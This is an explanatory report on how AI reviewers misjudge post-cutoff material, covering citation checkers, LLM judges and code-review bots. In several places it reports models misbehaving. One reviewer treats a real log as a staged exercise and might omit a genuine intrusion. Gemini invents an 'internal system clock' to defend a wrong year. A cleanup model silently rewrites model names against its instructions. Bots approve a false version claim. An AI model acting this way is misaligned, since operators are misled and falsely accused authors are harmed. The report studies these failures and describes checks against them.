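Among older references, an AI reviewer fails to recognize fabricated ones more often than genuine ones, so failing to recognize one roughly triples the probability that it is fabricated. The reviewer recognizes no references published after its training cutoff, whether genuine or fabricated, so failing to recognize one is not evidence of fabrication, and the probability stays at 2%. If 10% of recent references were fabricated, it would stay at 10%.

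A manuscript with 15 post-cutoff references would contain, on average, 14.7 genuine ones and 0.3 fabricated ones. A reviewer that flagged every reference it did not recognise would flag all 15, catching any fabricated ones but also raising about 14.7 false alarms. Even among references from before the cutoff, about fifteen of every sixteen flags would be wrong, so not recognising a paper is a reason to look it up but is never enough to report it as fabricated.

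A better memory for older papers makes the reviewer more misleading. If the model failed to recognise only 5% of genuine older papers, non-recognition would raise the probability of fabrication to 29%. An operator who tested the reviewer on older manuscripts would see a useful signal and might come to trust it, but the signal would still be useless for papers published after the cutoff. It would weaken gradually as the cutoff approached. In the thinly covered months just before the cutoff, the model might miss 80% of genuine papers, and the probability would then be 2.5%.

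A reviewer that can answer only "true" or "false" has to pick one even when it doesn't know. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave models claims about invented people, each with one report from an invented news outlet. When the 14-billion-parameter model phi4 had to choose between true and false, it called 79% of the false claims false. Those answers mostly reflected a lack of knowledge, since the models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. Once phi4 could also answer "unsure", it chose that for 68% of the false claims and "false" for none. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" for 89% and "false" for none.

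### A world that looks staged

In the staged-world inference, a reviewer concludes that the material as a whole is staged. Suppose a reviewer gets a server log from December 2026 that mentions five things the reviewer has never come across, such as a new AI model, a new software version and a new company. The reviewer could treat each one as a separate error, or explain all five at once by concluding that somebody wrote the log as an exercise.

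The same illustrative figures show why that conclusion can seem well supported. Let 2% of logs be staged, and let every staged log contain five unfamiliar names. A model that takes its training cutoff for the present expects to miss each genuine name 30% of the time. If it treats the names as independent, it expects to miss all five in a genuine log only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the log is staged is then

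0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00243) ≈ 89%.

After ten months of change, all five names would probably be unfamiliar in a genuine log too, so a model that allowed for this would keep the probability at 2%. Because the five unfamiliar names share one cause, the passage of time, they are not separate pieces of evidence.

A model that has concluded the log is an exercise can also dismiss a correction such as "Today is 6 December 2026" as part of the exercise, and so remain confused about the date. The suspicion has some basis, because developers do test models on invented material. But it can cause missed incidents as well as false alarms, because a reviewer that mistakes a real break-in for a drill may leave it out of its report or describe it as a well-made scenario.

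### Judges that overrule the reference answer

In the cases so far, the reviewer had no information about the new item. Often, though, its training data includes an older fact that the new one contradicts, such as the previous holder of an office. Experiments on LLM judges, which are reviewer models that grade answers, show what can happen in this situation, even when the operator supplies the answer to grade against.

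Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four public collections and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. A "plausible" replacement was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. A "random" one was the same type of answer, such as a person or a number, taken from another question. For each question, the researchers also wrote one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. Thirteen judges then graded both sentences against each reference. The judges only had to compare each sentence with the reference, so they should have accepted any sentence that matched it.

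The table shows how often five of the judges accepted a sentence that matched the replaced reference. The general questions come from the NQ-Open collection and the science questions from SciQ.

| Judge | General, plausible | General, random | Science, plausible | Science, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.8% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 50.3% | 76.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
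| Qwen-3-30B | 96.0% | 50.6% | 81.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.3% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

GPT-4o rejected 29% of the matching answers to general questions even when the replacement was plausible, while GPT-5 almost never did. Of the two Qwen models of the same size, the "think" version nearly always followed the reference, which suggests that reasoning before the verdict makes much of the difference. Model size alone did not help consistently.

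When the general questions had random replacements as reference answers, GPT-4o also rejected 91.7% of the sentences giving the original, true answer. That was correct, because they didn't match the reference, and it shows that GPT-4o wasn't grading only by its own knowledge. It rejected most sentences whether they matched the reference or gave the true answer, as if an answer had to satisfy both the reference and its memory. A reviewer that did the same would raise false alarms. Qwen-2.5-72B made the opposite error on science questions, accepting 77% of the original answers although they contradicted the random reference.

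Two further comparisons suggest that stored knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure when they agreed with the reference. The loss was also larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

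Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. On the general questions, random replacements lowered its accuracy over both kinds of sentence by 37.3 percentage points. Telling it to rely only on the reference cut the loss to 22.5 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 40.3. With plausible replacements, which look more like real updates, reasoning cut the loss from 13.0 points to 8.1. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict on a random replacement into a wrong one. In all of them, the model openly overrode the reference. In one, the reference gave the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected the matching answer because the enemy is Shere Khan.

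GPT-4o did its task incorrectly even though it was right about Mowgli. The main limit on this evidence is that the replacement references were false, whereas a post-cutoff fact is true. A judge has better grounds to resist an absurd reference than a recent one. The effect was also weaker for questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because models are less confident in those answers. A judge may therefore readily accept a new exchange rate but resist most when a long-settled fact has just changed.

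Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested a case closer to a genuine update. They used two small judges to decide which claims another model should learn. Some claims were updates, in which the researchers changed a well-known fact and treated the new version as true. Others were new facts about invented people. The researchers included a sentence from a trusted source with about half of the claims and told the judges in the prompt that such a source was correct. The table shows the share of true claims that each judge accepted.

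| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| New fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| Update to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| New fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Update to a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

phi4 accepted almost every sourced claim about people it had never heard of, but fewer than a third of the sourced claims that contradicted something it knew. The source was equally reliable in both cases, so the older knowledge is the likeliest reason for the difference. The zeros show the unfamiliarity inference in its plainest form, though these judges could answer only true or false.

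The researchers also tested whether the degree to which a claim contradicted the model's answer could separate updates from lies. They measured how much less probability the model assigned to each claim than to its own answer. A threshold on this measure held back 77% of lies about known facts and 75% of genuine updates. It barely distinguished the two because both differ from what the model learned.

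More reports make judges more willing to accept both updates and lies. In the later experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6% of updates when they were presented alone and 41% when three differently worded reports supported them. For lies about known facts, the share rose from 6% to 31%.

A model with no earlier belief about an event may accept almost any claim about it. *FutureBench* (2026) asked models about post-cutoff events and gave them a passage containing a planted false answer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini adopted more than 91% of these answers. A "Verify" prompt made Claude 3.7 more cautious, but of the 247 responses that stopped repeating the false answer, 243 became refusals and only four became correct. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. The same gap in knowledge can therefore cause false alarms in one review and missed errors in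 another, depending on the model's earlier beliefs and the prompt.

### How to diagnose a single alarm

An operator who suspects that a finding comes from a wrong date can check it in four steps.

1. **Find the date of the item.** Compare it with the reviewer's training cutoff and with the day of the review. If the item falls between the two, a wrong date or a gap in knowledge is a likely cause. If it is well before the cutoff, look for another cause first, though the model may know little about the last months before its cutoff. If it is later than the day of the review, the alarm may be right.

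2. **Find the stated reason.** "Future date", "no record of this paper" and "appears to be a simulated log" point to the future-date, unfamiliarity and staged-world inferences. A bare verdict such as "invalid reference" points to none of them, so ask the reviewer for a reason with every finding. The stated reason is a clue and not proof, since a model can give one that played no part in its verdict.

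3. **Rerun the review with the date supplied.** Change nothing else, and repeat both versions several times, because answers can vary from run to run. If the alarm consistently disappears, the future-date inference probably caused it. If it returns as "I can find no trace of this paper", the cause is unfamiliarity. If the model disputes the date, it is treating the material as staged.

4. **Check an outside record.** The rerun explains the alarm but does not show whether the item is real, because a model that has the date may also wave a forgery through. Look for a matching title, authors and year, or for the exact version in a package registry.

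Finding no record of a paper doesn't show whether it exists. Databases take time to add recent papers, and Kim and colleagues found that genuine papers are routinely missing from any one of them. Letting the reviewer interpret the record is also risky. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether the internet standards cited in an answer were still in force, then deleted 24 replacements from the record. From the documents alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 23 of the 24 outdated standards. With the incomplete record, which listed them as in force, it recognised one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of these catches but also brought back false alarms about standards that were still valid.

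Some alarms about dates remain valid after all four steps. If today is 6 December 2026, a log line that records a completed login on 14 March 2027 must be wrong, whatever the reviewer's cutoff. The cause may be a badly set clock or a forger's mistake, but the reviewer is right to report it. A reply logged before the request it answers is also suspicious, and a reviewer can notice that without knowing today's date. However, a future date can be genuine if it belongs to a planned event or the cover of a journal issue.

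A fabricated reference with a recent date is harder to handle. Suppose reference 23 really were invented, and the reviewer flagged it because "September 2026 lies in the future". The reviewer would be right for the wrong reason, and would have flagged a genuine paper with the same date too. Given the correct date, it might miss the fabrication. Better grounds would be an identifier that leads to a different article, or a journal issue whose contents page doesn't list the paper. The editor can check either of these, and neither depends on the model's training data.

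## Checking papers and references

A reference is easier to check than most claims in a manuscript. As Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem note in *Phantom References* (2026), it either leads to a real work with compatible authors or it doesn't. A reviewer model can look the work up or rely on what it learned in training, but the second method doesn't work for papers from after its training cutoff.

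### The four steps of a check

To check reference 23, the recent paper on leak detection, the checker first extracts the entry from the manuscript and splits it into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and any identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code a publisher gives a paper). It then searches the web or a library index, compares what it finds with the entry, and gives a verdict. A language model doing this work can rely on its memory instead of the evidence at any of these steps.

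| Step | Proper evidence | How memory can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The entry as printed | The model "corrects" an unfamiliar title to an older one it knows |
| Search | Results from an index or the web | The model decides that the paper doesn't exist and never searches |
| Match | The record that the search found | The model compares the entry with an early draft it remembers |
| Verdict | The result of the comparison | The model takes an empty search as proof of its own doubts |

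*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that separates these steps. One model extracts the entry. The system then looks for it among references it has already verified. If that fails, it searches the web and, as a last resort, scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the entry with the search results under a prompt that forbids outside knowledge. Titles of academic works must match word for word, apart from capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. The prompt is more lenient about authors' initials and shortened author lists, and it allows a preprint (a version posted before journal publication) and the published paper to be dated up to two years apart.

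The paper writes the basic rule as a product:

S = I(title) × I(authors) × I(identifier) × I(venue) × I(year)

Each I is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 if it does not, so one mismatch makes S zero and the reference counts as fake. If each of the five comparisons wrongly failed for 2% of genuine references, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of genuine references would be counted as fake. The system also has no final verdict of "not found", so it calls a genuine paper fake if none of its searches finds it.

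### What CiteAudit found

Shi and colleagues tested their system and seven others on two sets of references. The controlled set has 3,586 genuine references from open bibliographic collections and 2,500 fakes. The researchers made the fakes by altering genuine references, changing the title in 1,000, the authors in 1,000 and other fields in 500. The second set, drawn from real manuscripts and scholarly records, has 2,889 genuine references and 467 fakes. At least two of the researchers reviewed each label.

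| System | False alarms, controlled set | False alarms, real manuscripts | Fakes missed, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 (0%) | 1,379 (47.7%) | 101 (21.6%) |
| GPTZero | 623 (17.4%) | 1,358 (47.0%) | 129 (27.6%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1,370 (38.2%) | 1,104 (38.2%) | 233 (49.9%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 940 (26.2%) | 757 (26.2%) | 372 (79.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,364 (93.8%) | 756 (26.2%) | 118 (25.3%) |
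| Gemini 3 Pro | 511 (14.2%) | 412 (14.3%) | 116 (24.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 381 (10.6%) | 306 (10.6%) | 384 (82.2%) |
| CiteAudit's own system | 136 (3.8%) | 149 (5.2%) | 23 (4.9%) |

GPT-5.2 rejected no genuine references in the controlled set. In real manuscripts, it rejected almost half of the genuine references, and about four in five of its flags were wrong. An operator who had tested it only on clean library records would not have seen this problem.

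The paper does not break these errors down by publication date, so the share that the training cutoff caused is unknown. If the manuscripts cited newer work than the library collections, that could help explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on the manuscripts, but it would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so much better.

Failed searches are another possible cause. When the researchers tried commercial models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to, and it was often unclear where their evidence came from. A third possible cause is mismatched details, since real reference lists contain abbreviations, missing fields and early versions of titles that can make a genuine paper look wrong.

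The figures also need replication. For Qwen, Mixtral, Gemini and Llama, the false-alarm rate on the first set predicts the count on the second to within one reference. Chance would usually produce a difference of about twenty. Shi and colleagues cite the consistency between the sets as support for their controlled data, but they don't explain why the match is so close.

### The effect of publication date

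HALLMARK, the test of citation checkers by Kim and colleagues, compares older and newer papers. The researchers asked models without search tools to judge genuine papers from machine-learning conferences, first from 2021 to 2023 and then 300 from 2024 and 2025, with fabricated or altered references mixed into both sets. The cutoffs marked "by" are the researchers' estimates of the latest possible date.

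| Model | Training cutoff | Genuine 2021–23 papers flagged | Genuine 2024–25 papers flagged | Faulty 2024–25 references caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | by August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% | 89.9% |
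| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | by August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 flagged 56.2% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. It also flagged every faulty reference from 2025, so for that year its flags were almost no help in telling fake references from genuine ones. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is eleven months later, flagged 28.0% of the genuine 2024 papers and 56.8% of the 2025 ones. The later cutoff helped, but all the 2024 papers that GPT-5.4 still flagged came out before its training data ended.

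Other factors besides the cutoff affect how often a model flags recent papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have the same cutoff, yet Flash flagged more than twice as many. The two Claude models' flagging rates hardly changed between the periods, perhaps because the models remembered the newer papers. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real recent papers and asked for the authors and venues. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled only 29% of the papers but accepted 84% of those it could not recall. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92%.

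Opus therefore seems able to see an unfamiliar title without concluding that someone made it up. The drawback is that Opus missed 28% of the faulty recent references, while GPT-5.1 missed only 4%. When a prompt reminded GPT-5.1 of its cutoff, most of its accusations changed to "uncertain", but it also answered "uncertain" for more than half of the older references.

These results count verdicts, so they don't show whether a model thought 2025 was in the future or simply didn't know the papers. They can also change over time. In September 2026, four months after the first run, the researchers repeated the test on the 2021–2023 papers with the same prompt and settings. The service answering as Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 15.4% of the genuine papers, up from 7.2%.

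### When a search finds nothing

A search tool can increase false alarms, even for papers that the model should know. On the 2021–2023 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.7% of genuine references when working from memory and 43.1% when allowed up to five lookups. Kim and colleagues found that models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match.

They measured the effect of that habit with a simple program that searched three databases for each title. When the program flagged every reference missing from at least one database, it wrongly flagged 72.9% of genuine papers. Flagging only references missing from all three cut that rate to 4.9%, but it also cut the share of faulty references caught from 83.5% to 25.1%. Many faulty references carry the title of a real paper, so a title search finds a match.

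Naboulsi (2026) ran into the same problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study of how often models invent sources. Twelve versions of open models answered 900 questions under four prompts and produced 40,840 citations. An automatic check against five databases classed 21.7% of the citations as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. On a sample that a person had labelled, the check agreed with the person only 46% of the time.

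Naboulsi gives two reasons for the poor agreement. The check could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases, and it could not determine whether a real work supported the claim it was cited for. Because of the second reason, the 46% does not measure how often the check flagged real works as fake. The figure also rests on one person's labels. But a training cutoff cannot explain the poor agreement, because the check used databases rather than a model's memory.

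Naboulsi had no access key for Semantic Scholar, one of the five databases, during these runs. The only error a missing database can cause is to make a real citation look fabricated. To correct such errors, a model with web search re-examined the 31,980 citations that the check had not confirmed. That model's searches also got worse during the study, and it then failed to confirm some real works.

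Mistakes like these can produce alarming but unfounded claims. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers were "phantoms". A reader's question prompted a review, which found that the figure came from errors in the checking process. The new version never treats an unanswered query as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

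In a large check, many references go unmatched for ordinary reasons. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and their first pass left 4.9% without a match. Many of these were news articles or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. Removing the non-academic sources and repairing the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar.

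### Conference scans and AI peer reviews

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, drew attention to invented references by scanning conference papers. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, describes a scan of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Three to five peer reviewers had missed each problem the scan found. The company then scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53.

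Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases and flags any reference it cannot find or can only partly match. The company says the tool is more than 99% accurate. CiteAudit measured its accuracy at 55.7% on references from real manuscripts, though it counted every flag as a final verdict. A GPTZero employee reviewed every flag in the NeurIPS scan, so the tool's false-alarm rate does not apply to the published list.

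The conferences also had people check flagged papers before penalizing them. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process (ICLR, 2026) describes a checker that used several databases and a web search and had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references when authors had translated foreign-language titles into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. ICLR rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal.

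ACL, a language technology conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, after experts confirmed that some of the papers' references did not exist. Neither conference names a training cutoff as a cause of false flags.

AI reviewers could also make this error when they write reviews, for example by complaining that a new dataset doesn't exist or that a paper compares itself with a "future" model. There is little direct evidence of this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, where a leading model with web search reviewed the submissions in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, participants generally found the reviews helpful and preferred them to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. But the survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how often the AI reviewer wrongly denied that something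 recent existed.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding methods in the subfield, losing track of material across long documents, or making too much of minor issues.

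None of these is an error about dates, but the study was unlikely to reveal many such errors. The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, and the AI reviewers read drafts from before peer review. Most of the work cited in those drafts must have been older than the training cutoffs of the three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The study gives a reason not to confirm one model's warning by asking another. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans. Two models with similar cutoffs may both fail to recognise reference 23, so their agreement would not be further evidence that something is wrong with it.

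The Decoder reports that some authors withdrew their ICLR 2026 submissions because they believed language models had written the reviews. It also describes a submission called "BrainMIND", whose reference list contained invented titles and co-authors named "Jane Doe". A reviewer could suspect such a list without knowing today's date.

The best evidence that a training cutoff causes false alarms about references therefore comes from controlled tests such as HALLMARK. The error may be rare in real peer review, where many systems can search, or the people who correct it may not record the cause.

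### The cost of an accusation and of a miss

Invented references are a growing problem. Zhao and colleagues compared the share of unmatched references with its level before language models were widely used, and treated the excess as invented. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science working papers.

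Later review seldom removes invented references. When Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

The way people prompt models may also increase the number of bad references. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking post-trained models for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused source from 34.2% to 73.7%. These were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

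A false accusation does a different kind of harm. A flag points at a named author, and at ICLR or ACL a confirmed one costs the author the paper. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged reference is fabricated, *M* the cost of missing a fabrication and *F* the cost of a false accusation. Accusing the author without further checks is worthwhile only if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or M / F > (1 − p) / p.

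If the only evidence against a post-cutoff paper is that the reviewer doesn't recognise it, *p* stays at the base rate, as in the earlier Bayes example. At a base rate of 2%, a miss would have to be 49 times as harmful as a false accusation to justify accusing anyone. At arXiv's estimated 0.39%, the ratio would be about 255. Few editors would accept either ratio. But if the flag only prompts someone to look the paper up, *F* shrinks to a few minutes of work, and checking becomes reasonable even when *p* is small.

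The time needed to check each flag still limits what a large conference can do. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions. Suppose that each had 40 references and that 2% of them were fabricated. At the rates CiteAudit measured on real manuscripts, its own system would catch about 14,900 fabrications and wrongly flag about 39,500 genuine references. At two minutes per flag, people would need about 1,800 hours to check every flag. GPT-5.2 would catch about 12,200 fabrications and wrongly flag about 365,000 genuine references, which would take more than 12,000 hours to check.

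False alarms caused by the training cutoff also affect some authors more than others. GPT-5.1 flagged nearly every genuine paper from 2025, so a reviewer like it would cast the most suspicion on authors who had kept up best with their field.

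## Checking logs, code and agent transcripts

A citation usually has one date, but a server log can have a timestamp on every line, and code can contain many version numbers. An AI reviewer that assumes the wrong date or has outdated knowledge can therefore repeat the same error many times in one file. The evidence from technical work consists of case reports, mainly forum posts, a proposed code change and one project's working notes. These reports show how the errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

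### Correct logs that look faulty

In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, apparently posted in January 2026, a developer using the name raoul describes showing a model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model, running in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, took the date as a sign of a bug in the log and tried to fix it. The developer kept explaining that it really was 2026, but the model would not make the requested changes.

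An earlier thread on the same forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), includes some of the model's reasoning. A user had asked for help with a script whose output contained 2025 dates. Gemini called the dates "far in the future" and blamed the clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologised only for the word "far", on the grounds that April 2025 was just a year away.

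The user then told Gemini that the date was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini listed four explanations: the user had made a typing mistake, sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. It rated the typing mistake most likely and did not consider that the user might be right. Gemini then answered that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024. It had no such clock and had apparently combined the user's day and month with the year it assumed. Google gives January 2025 as the training cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the assumed date was probably months before the model's training data ended.

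Others in the thread described similar problems. One wrote that Gemini models either kept describing 2025 as the future or treated anything newer than their training data as a typo. Another shared a security camera image and was told that the year was wrong.

The most serious case in the thread involved Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network. Gemini repeatedly attributed a fault to a wrong date in the user's environment, and the user looked for the cause before realising that the model's date was wrong. The explanation would have seemed credible to an administrator because Active Directory logins can fail when computers' clocks differ by more than a few minutes.

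### Three timestamps

A reviewer needs to report some strange timestamps. Suppose an operator collects a server log at 09:00 on 6 December 2026 and gives that time to a reviewer whose training cutoff is January 2026. The server starts a backup every night at 22:00. All times are in UTC. The table compares the correct verdict on three log entries with the verdict of a reviewer that assumes it is still January 2026.

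| Entry | Reviewer that assumes January 2026 | Correct verdict | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026, 22:00:04: backup started | Alarm | No alarm | The time is before collection and fits the schedule |
| 5 December 2026, 21:47:31: the same backup finished | Alarm | Alarm | A backup cannot finish before it starts |
| 8 December 2026, 03:15:00: administrator logged in | Alarm | Alarm | A log cannot record a login that has not happened yet |

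Two rules produce the correct verdicts. Let *t* be the timestamp of a completed event, *D* the time when the operator collected the log, and *m* a margin for differences between clocks. The reviewer should raise an alarm if

t > D + m, or t(finish) < t(start) − m.

Neither rule uses the training cutoff. The cutoff determines which software names the reviewer might recognise in the log, but not whether a timestamp is possible.

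The reviewer that assumes it is January gets two of the three verdicts right, but only because it thinks every entry is dated in the future. It would also flag ten thousand correct entries from the same week, which would make the two real faults hard to find.

The margin *m* depends on what the operator knows about the clocks. If they all use UTC and are synchronised, a minute is more than enough. If the entries give local times without a time zone, the margin has to be about a day, because local times around the world differ by up to 26 hours. The login on 8 December is 42 hours after collection, so it should raise an alarm with either margin.

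The reviewer should report the contradiction in the backup's timestamps without alleging tampering. The finish time is 12 minutes and 33 seconds before the start time, but a second machine with its clock an hour behind might have recorded the finish. The backup would then have taken a little over 47 minutes, which is ordinary. The login could also have an innocent cause, such as a clock set two days ahead, but someone should check it because it involves an administrator's account.

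*D* has to be the time of collection, which may be much earlier than the review. If the operator reviewed the same log on 20 December and supplied only that date, the login on 8 December would appear to be in the past, and the reviewer would miss it.

### Corrections that nobody sees

A false alarm leaves the original record in place, but a model with permission to edit can replace a correct entry with a wrong one without reporting anything. *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, another post on Google's forum, describes a model used to clean up speech transcripts by removing filler words, fixing punctuation and joining broken sentences. It also changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Claude Opus 4" to "Opus 3".

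Claude Sonnet 5 is a real model, and GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models* lists it among those available for code review. But whether it exists doesn't matter in a transcript, which should record what the speaker said even if the speaker was wrong. The user tried three system prompts, one of which began by banning changes to version numbers in capital letters. The small model being tested followed that ban about one time in three. The user had not tested larger models, so the failure may be specific to this one.

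Such a change can destroy the meaning of a sentence. If an engineer said, "Errors rose after we moved from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 5", the cleaned transcript might describe a move from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.5. Nobody could recover the second name from that text alone. An operator can guard against this by keeping the raw transcript and using an ordinary program to compare the numbers in the two versions, which doesn't require a list of existing AI models.

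Coding assistants can make similar substitutions. In *Gemini Code Assist persistently prefers using deprecated "google-generativeai"*, a developer described how Google's own assistant kept changing code that used Google's newer library, google-genai, back to the older one. The assistant first responded that the two libraries were the same, and then that google-genai did not exist in PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. The developer supplied links and got an apology, but the assistant later went back to the old library. A correction acknowledged in conversation may not last, so the developer has to check later edits as well.

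### Versions that "do not exist"

Code-review bots are models that comment on proposed changes to a program, called pull requests. *FALSE BUG*, a report on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, is about Cursor's own bot, BugBot. A developer had replaced the model name "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest" with "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". BugBot reported that the new name was invalid because "Claude 4" did not exist, and warned that requests to the model would fail.

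The name was valid and ends with the date 14 May 2025. The developer's copy of Cursor dated from 21 June of that year, so the model was probably only weeks old when BugBot rejected its name. BugBot also objected that the name broke Anthropic's naming conventions. The number comes before "sonnet" in the older name and after it in the newer one. A reviewer can learn such a pattern from old examples and mistake it for a rule, although the company can change it.

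The developer suspected that BugBot used an older model and that its prompt did not include the date. Even with the date, BugBot would not have known whether the name was valid, but one request to the model would have shown whether it was. The forum closed the thread automatically with no fix recorded.

In March 2026, several bots accepted the same false claim about the version number of actions/checkout, a component that copies a project's code into an automated job on the code-sharing website GitHub. *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (justin808, 2026) proposed replacing version 6 with version 4 on the grounds that version 6 did not exist and version 4 was the latest.

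Version 6 had existed for at least six weeks. On 1 February, Dependabot, a program that checks for newer releases of a project's components, had suggested that another project upgrade from version 5.0.1 to 6.0.2. Relax-and-Recover's *#3559 PR merged* (2026) reproduces the message, which quotes the component's release notes. Dependabot got the version right because it checks published releases instead of relying on a model's memory.

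All three AI reviewers that commented on justin808's change repeated the error. Cursor Bugbot called version 6 "non-existent" in its summary. Greptile gave the change a confidence score of five out of five and called it safe to merge. Claude described it as a "straightforward, correct fix". justin808 merged the change on 16 March, which moved that job back two major versions.

The three approvals may not be independent evidence, because the description of the change already stated that version 6 did not exist, and the bots may have copied that claim instead of relying on their own memories. The branch name contains "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent, which suggests that an AI may have written the change too. The only test listed in the description checked the file's formatting, so it could pass even if the version number was wrong.

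The harm was probably small. Version 4 is real, and Greptile noted that the project's other automated jobs already used it, so the change made the files consistent. A bot that rejected a security update for the same reason could do much more damage.

### What wider samples of code reviews contain

People post on forums when something has gone wrong, so these cases reveal little about ordinary reviews. Two developers' records of their own projects provide some balance. In *gemini code assist deprecation*, Maynard went through 54 comments that Gemini made in 11 reviews and judged 53 worth acting on. At most one of the 54 could therefore have been a false alarm about a date or version. But the count does not show how many of the reviewed changes contained anything newer than Gemini's training data. If few did, Gemini had few chances to make this error.

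brandonwie (2026), in *AI PR Review Validation Patterns*, lists twelve recurring problems in reviews by Claude, Copilot and other tools. None comes from a wrong date or an unfamiliar version. On one change to a set of documentation files, 12 of Copilot's 18 findings were complaints about a table-formatting error that did not exist.

One problem on the list resembles a cutoff error. Claude reported that a test contradicted the program, but it had been looking at the main copy of the code instead of the copy the change was meant for. An earlier change had already removed the lines it cited. Claude's information was out of date because it had the wrong copy, not because its training had ended, so supplying today's date would not have helped.

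A useful error rate would be the share of changes mentioning a post-cutoff item in which the reviewer wrongly objects to that item. Neither developer recorded this.

### Judges of AI answers and transcripts

LLM judges grade agent transcripts as well as single answers. A transcript records the messages an AI agent wrote and the tools it used. An agent with a search tool can find information newer than the judge's training data, and the judge may then mistake the agent's more up-to-date answer for a fabrication.

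This seems to have happened in a project that connects language models to US Census data. *DEC-4B-022* (2026), an entry in the project's decision log, describes a comparison between a system with the project's additions, called the treatment, and a control without them. According to *Consultation Quality Score (CQS) Rubric Specification*, which covers a later version of the comparison, the control was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tools, while the full system could retrieve live Census data. Models from three vendors each judged the answers to 39 questions six times, giving 702 judgements.

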